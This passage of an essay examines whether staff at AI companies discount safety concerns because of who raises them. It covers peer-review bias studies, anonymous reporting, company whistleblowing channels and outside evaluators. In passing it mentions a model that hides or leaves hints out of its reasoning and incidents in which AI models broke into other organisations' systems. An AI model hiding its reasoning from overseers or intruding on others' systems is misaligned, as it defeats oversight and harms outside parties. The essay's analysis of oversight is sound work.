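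*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that, under plausible conditions, the test Tomkins and colleagues used can report a nonexistent bias at least half of the time, when it should do so less than 5% of the time. Noisy scores are one way this could happen. When two reviewers who could not see names scored the same paper, the correlation between their scores was only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers on average, scores this noisy will reflect only part of the extra quality, and the analysis will wrongly attribute the rest to favouritism.

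Giving every reviewer the same paper avoids that problem. In an experiment described by Tomkins and colleagues, Okike and others sent an invented paper to 256 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal. Some reviewers saw that it was credited to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and the rest did not. Among the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names had about three times the odds of judging the paper favourably.

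A more notorious test by Peters and Ceci is harder to interpret. They took twelve published articles by prestigious authors and resubmitted them to the same journals under false names from made-up institutions. Three were recognised, and reviewers rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit a comparison set under the original names. If the journals rejected 80% of all submissions, there would be a 44% chance of their rejecting at least eight of nine papers without any bias.

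The effect of a name also varies between settings. In an experiment with 1,498 papers at an economics journal, authors from the best-known institutions gained nothing when reviewers could see who they were. *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the evidence, calls such biases highly sensitive to context. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how much less weight people at an AI company would give a concern because of the camp they associate with the person raising it. The figures do make it likely that a name can sway experts even when they have the whole paper in front of them, as the engineer's manager would have the whole file.

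### A retracted study and the costs of anonymity

If knowing who raised a concern distorts how people judge it, employees could report anonymously, but this seemed to backfire in one experiment. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, Hunton and Rose (2011) asked 83 experienced audit committee members, who oversee companies' accounts, to judge an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports. They reported that members found anonymous allegations less credible and gave fewer resources to investigating them.

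That result no longer counts as evidence, because the journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. He had also produced the data for this study and gave the journal nothing to support them. Rose asked for the retraction. The data can't be confirmed, though nobody has shown that they were invented.

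Even without that study, it is reasonable to expect readers to have some doubts about an unsigned warning, because they cannot judge the sender's skill or past accuracy. Suppose the two colleagues in the earlier worked example are equally likely to have examined the model. An unsigned warning should then raise the manager's estimate to 19%, slightly above the 14% for a signed warning from the doom-leaning colleague and far below the 53% for one from the skeptic.

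In a small team, anonymity may not hide the sender. Suppose the manager of five evaluators thinks that one of them, an engineer seen as pessimistic about AI risk, is three times as likely as each of the others to test for hidden reasoning. If an unsigned file of transcripts from such a test arrives, the manager should estimate a 43% chance that the engineer sent it. A manager who treats that guess as a certainty will discount the concern as much as if the engineer had signed it, and the engineer cannot defend it by citing a good track record without admitting to having sent the file.

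### Reporting channels at three companies

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary discussion, but staff can also go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous hotline. The team can reply through the hotline without learning who sent the message. Compliance reviews each concern with subject experts and can pass it to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee.

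The review only checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and under the policy it is "not considered a formal investigation". OpenAI normally promises an update within 30 days for reports of misconduct, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns. The engineer, whose model ships in two weeks, could follow the policy exactly and hear back after the release. The ban on retaliation wouldn't help either, since a manager can give a warning less weight without acting against the person who sent it.

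Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published its policy for the anonymous channel in December 2025. Reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they are about that officer, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies. A model that leaves hints out of its reasoning may not break any rule in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the engineer's concern might not qualify for this channel.

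Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's code of conduct covers DeepMind staff, describes ways to report a problem, and forbids retaliation.

None of the three companies appears to publish what happens to the concerns it receives. AIWI wrote in December 2025 that if Anthropic released regular figures on use and outcomes, it would be the first AI company in the world to do so. Anthropic had promised to monitor its system and, in a review with METR, had informally shared some information about how the system was used. OpenAI's January 2026 policy does not mention public reports. Employees therefore can't see whether anonymous concerns fare better or worse than signed ones, or how many concerns turn out to be right.

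### Hiding the name until someone has judged the evidence

The engineer's company could weaken the effect of the remark at lunch by having a reviewer read the transcripts without the engineer's name and write down how likely the model is to have a serious problem. The reviewer would then learn the name and could change the estimate, but only with a written reason.

The reviewer starts without knowing the engineer's record, which may include a justified reputation for false alarms. If the reviewer later learns that this engineer often sends only the tests that looked bad, the reviewer should lower the estimate sharply, but may not. Tomkins and colleagues showed the names to all the reviewers at the end of their experiment. Those who had not seen the names before changed about 4% of their scores during the discussion that followed, compared with 3% for the others, a difference that could easily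 be chance. So forming a first verdict without knowing the engineer's record may protect the engineer from deserved correction as well as from prejudice.

The company could reduce this problem by attaching the engineer's record without the name, for example "six earlier warnings, two of which proved right". In a small team the record might still identify the engineer, but the reviewer would at least be thinking about accuracy.

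Names also have to be hidden before people choose what to read. Before the conference assigned any papers, reviewers said which ones they wanted to review. Those who could see authors' names asked for about 20 on average, compared with 25 for those who could not, and they leaned towards authors from top universities and companies. A manager who sees the engineer's name in an inbox could likewise pass over the file, so the transcripts would need to go to a shared queue without the name.

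### Having a skeptic check and present the file

The engineer could instead ask a skeptical colleague to rerun the test and take the result to the manager. The manager would probably take the warning more seriously from a skeptic.

But the skeptic also filters the warnings. In the worked example, if the skeptic judges independently and passes on only the warnings they agree with, the manager receives 45 of the doom-leaning colleague's 90 correct warnings and 27 of the 540 false alarms. Of the warnings the manager receives, 63% are correct, but the manager gets no warning about 55 of the 100 hazardous models, compared with 10 when the colleague writes directly.

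The company could require the skeptic to present every concern and add a separate opinion. This seems feasible, because the skeptics in the eight-week forecasting project learned to state the other side's arguments well without accepting them. But if the manager never hears where the concerns came from, the engineer's reputation still won't reflect how often the warnings turn out to be correct.

### Sending the file to an outside evaluator

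An outside evaluator need not know or care what the person who raised a concern thinks about AI risk. But outside evaluation can be slow. METR spent three weeks on each of its 2026 tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Evaluators who already work inside the company could be faster. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and Apollo is sending a team of six for four months.

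Much of what an engineer knows may never reach the published report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo could still publish the engineer's counts, because it could run the test itself, but it might not be able to publish a remark such as "our last three models did this too, and we stopped checking." Unlike the manager, the evaluator also starts out not knowing who has raised false alarms before, so it may spend days on a concern that the manager had good reason to set aside.

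Talking to evaluators can also be risky. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". Whichever account is right, an engineer who had read this would want written permission before sending anyone the transcripts.

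### Whether evaluators have a camp of their own

Some people already associate evaluators with a particular camp. Anthropic brought in METR to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) objected that METR's founders and staff had ties to effective altruism, which it called "cultish". The article treats those ties as reason enough for distrust, much as the engineer's manager treats a remark about extinction. It points to no mistake in METR's work.

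The connections are real. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, a more neutral Spanish account, lists several donors close to effective altruism. It also says that METR refuses money from the AI companies it evaluates and from their employees, but accepts free use of the companies' models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers a separate allegation that money from an Anthropic shareholder reaches METR through foundations. The allegation had drawn nearly 5 million views, but Protos had not verified it.

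Criticism also comes from people who fear extinction. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* counts METR, Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute as AI safety community projects, and argues that their work has ended up helping AI companies.

METR's record gives more reason to doubt that it protects Anthropic than to doubt that it is alarmist. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not "adequately" support its conclusion, and found that a staff survey the report cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. An evaluator that protected Anthropic would be unlikely to write that, but an alarmist one might. A skeptic would learn more from cases in which METR found less danger than people had expected.

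If METR agreed with the engineer that a model "hides" its reasoning, that agreement would count for less than an independent opinion, as it would between colleagues who had read the same memo. METR's rerun of the counts would still lose little of its value as evidence.

### An experiment inside AI companies

A direct test would need staff of AI companies as judges. Researchers could take eight concerns from past releases, including four that proved justified, and turn each into a one-page memo for every judge to read. They would assign each memo at random to one of four conditions: a doom-leaning author, a skeptical author, an author with no known views, or no named author. Author profiles would mention these views among ordinary details such as team and years of service, to make the study's purpose less obvious. Tomkins and colleagues made it a rule not to lie to participants, and researchers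 could follow that rule here by saying at the start that the authors were fictional.

Judges would estimate the chance of a serious problem and say whether they would assign an engineer to investigate for a day. The second answer matters because a manager can believe a warning and still do nothing. Suppose judges would investigate 50% of the memos attributed to authors with no known views and 40% of the same memos attributed to doom-leaning authors. The researchers would need about 385 answers for each profile to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With four profiles and eight memos per judge, they would need roughly 190 judges. If people responded as often as Okike's reviewers did, the researchers would have to invite a little over 400.

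Such a result would show that a discount exists, but not whether it is fair. To test fairness, half of the named profiles would also say how the author's last ten warnings had turned out. If judges discounted doom-leaning authors with no stated record but treated authors with identical records alike, they would be using the camp as a stand-in for a false-alarm rate, and a company could correct this by keeping records. If the discount remained when the records were identical, better records would not be enough. Because the company knows which of the eight concerns were real, the researchers could also count how many justified warnings the discount had caused judges to ignore. Adding records would require several times as many judges, and so probably more than one company.

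People may also judge a memo more carefully in a study than they would two weeks before a release. A company could run a follow-up study with real concerns, but hiding names on only some of them would be hard to defend, since a hazard might be missed because of random assignment. Tomkins and colleagues faced a milder version of this objection and addressed it by giving every paper both to reviewers who saw authors' names and to reviewers who did not. A company could likewise send each concern to two reviewers of each kind and investigate whenever either pair thought it should.
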